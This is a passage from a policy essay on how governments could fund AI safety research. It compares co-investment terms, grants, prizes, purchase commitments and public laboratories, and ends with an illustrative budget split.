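An example shows why the choice matters for investor signals. Suppose a company needs £2 million, half from an investor and half from the government. A good company returns £6 million and a bad one returns nothing. 20% of companies are good, and a check identifies good and bad companies correctly 70% of the time. The table shows the investor's average profit per company considered, before paying for the check.

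| Terms | Investing without a check | Investing only after a favourable check | Most the investor would pay for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | −£400,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Right to buy the state's share for £1.2 million | −£40,000 | £292,000 | £292,000 |
| State covers 75% of the investor's loss | £200,000 | £220,000 | £20,000 |

With the buy-out option, investors still lose their own £1 million when they choose badly and gain more when they find a good company, so they have a strong reason to check. With the guarantee, they can profit by backing every company without checking it, while the state loses an average of £1 million on each one. Their decision to invest then provides almost no information about whether a company is good.

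Extra profit doesn't always make investors more careful. If 40% of companies were good, an investor with the buy-out option would do best to back every company without checking. The option also costs taxpayers money because the state bears its share of the losses from every failure and gives up most of its gains from the successes.

Yozma is also an imperfect comparison. The OECD notes that Israel offered guarantees to foreign investors at around the same time, and the country had an influx of engineers and access to the American stock market. Private managers chose the companies, so Yozma improved investors' incentives without giving officials any independent judgement. Its successor has the same limitation. Globes reports that the state gives up some or all of its returns, and the state promises not to influence investment decisions, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Institutional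 Program*.

### Paying for neglected work

The simplest way to fund safety work that has no market is a separate budget with no matching requirement. The economic case for paying for research with wide benefits is well established. Lerner and Kegler cite an estimate by the economist Zvi Griliches that the social return on research exceeds the private return by 50–100%. By this estimate, if a company earns 10% on its research, society as a whole earns 15–20%.

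A separate budget removes a check on favouritism. Independent reviewers and written reasons can replace part of that check, and a lottery among closely ranked applications leaves officials fewer chances to help their friends.

Governments can also count donations as matching funds. The British Academy's small grants already combine government money with money from charities such as the Leverhulme Trust. This keeps an outside check on officials, but in AI safety, strictly requiring a matching donation would let a few large donors veto projects, as investors can in other fields. A government could avoid this by treating a donation as a reason to look closely at a project, while still considering projects without one.

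#### Prizes and purchase commitments

Officials who offer a prize don't have to choose a research team. A government could offer £10 million for a method that finds hidden objectives in AI models, and test each entry on models the entrants have never seen. A purchase commitment is similar, but pays for a product the government will use. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies had already developed much of the science, so this is better evidence that purchase commitments increase supply than that they produce new ideas.

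Prizes can attract too many entrants or too few. If there is a 50% chance that somebody wins £10 million, four equally good teams can each expect £1.25 million on average, which would justify spending £1 million. With ten teams, each can expect only £500,000, which is less than it would spend. Small research groups may also be unable to pay their costs in advance. A team can also design its method to pass the test without making AI safer, which is a particular danger in a field that lacks good measures of success.

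#### Public laboratories

A government can instead employ researchers itself. This suits work that depends on confidential information, such as testing a developer's unreleased model or studying how criminals might misuse it. It also suits research that may produce negative results, because a government laboratory doesn't need to sell a successful method.

A public laboratory has to compete with AI companies' salaries, and it can be hard to close if its work is poor. Its researchers may all follow the same director's ideas, which would be another source of correlated errors. Publishing their methods and giving some money to outside groups would make those errors easier to find.

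### What the government could lose

Officials who choose on their own may do worse than investors. Lerner argued in 2020 that many public efforts to promote entrepreneurship had failed because governments designed them badly, not because of bad luck. A government should therefore start with a small budget for independent choices and increase it only if its officials' scores predict results.

Speed is a more practical problem. An agency that needs four months to assess a company will miss most of the rounds it wants to join, because the average deal takes less than three. It can save time by scoring promising companies before they start raising money. If it still can't finish in time, it may have to pass up some good deals or accept that it is relying on the investor's judgment. Delay matters less for grants and for safety work without a market, where no other buyer is about to take the government's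 place.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose a government has 100 to spend on AI and cares about safety roughly as much as about having a domestic AI industry. The split below is an illustration, and no study has shown that these are the right amounts.

| Route | Total | Part for safety | Safety work it pays for | How officials choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-investment | 40 | 8 | Companies that secure AI systems or monitor AI agents | Blind score, then investor signals, with a cap on valuation |
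| Follow-on reserve | 10 | 2 | The same companies in a downturn | Opens when private investment falls well below its five-year average |
| Grants with no match | 25 | 20 | Alignment theory, open benchmarks, negative results and risks to outsiders | Reviewers with no stake, a few champion votes and a lottery for close cases |
| Procurement and prizes | 12 | 7 | Testing tools and other results that officials can specify | Performance on tests |
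| Public laboratory | 10 | 10 | Work with confidential models or information | Laboratory staff, with outside review |
| Evaluation | 3 | 0 | None directly | Independent auditors |

Safety work receives 47, of which only 10 depends on private investors. The government uses investors' information where a company has customers and a price, and pays for the rest itself. Procurement gets less than grants because it suits fewer kinds of safety research.

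If investors began to fund a type of research without public help, as they did with interpretability, the government would have reason to move that work from grants to co-investment or stop paying for it. It would still need to pay for results that companies kept to themselves.

The blind scores would show whether officials deserved more independence. If companies with high scores and no private backers did well, the government could move money out of matched deals. If the scores predicted nothing after several years, the government should rely more on investors when it buys shares in ordinary companies, but that finding wouldn't justify requiring a private match for research on alignment theory.

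The grant lottery would provide evidence more slowly. To detect a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%, evaluators would need to follow about 200 winners and 200 losers. If winning made no difference in a sample that large, the government should try larger grants or move the money to its laboratory. If it couldn't find enough good applicants for the lottery, it could spend some of the money on training researchers first.
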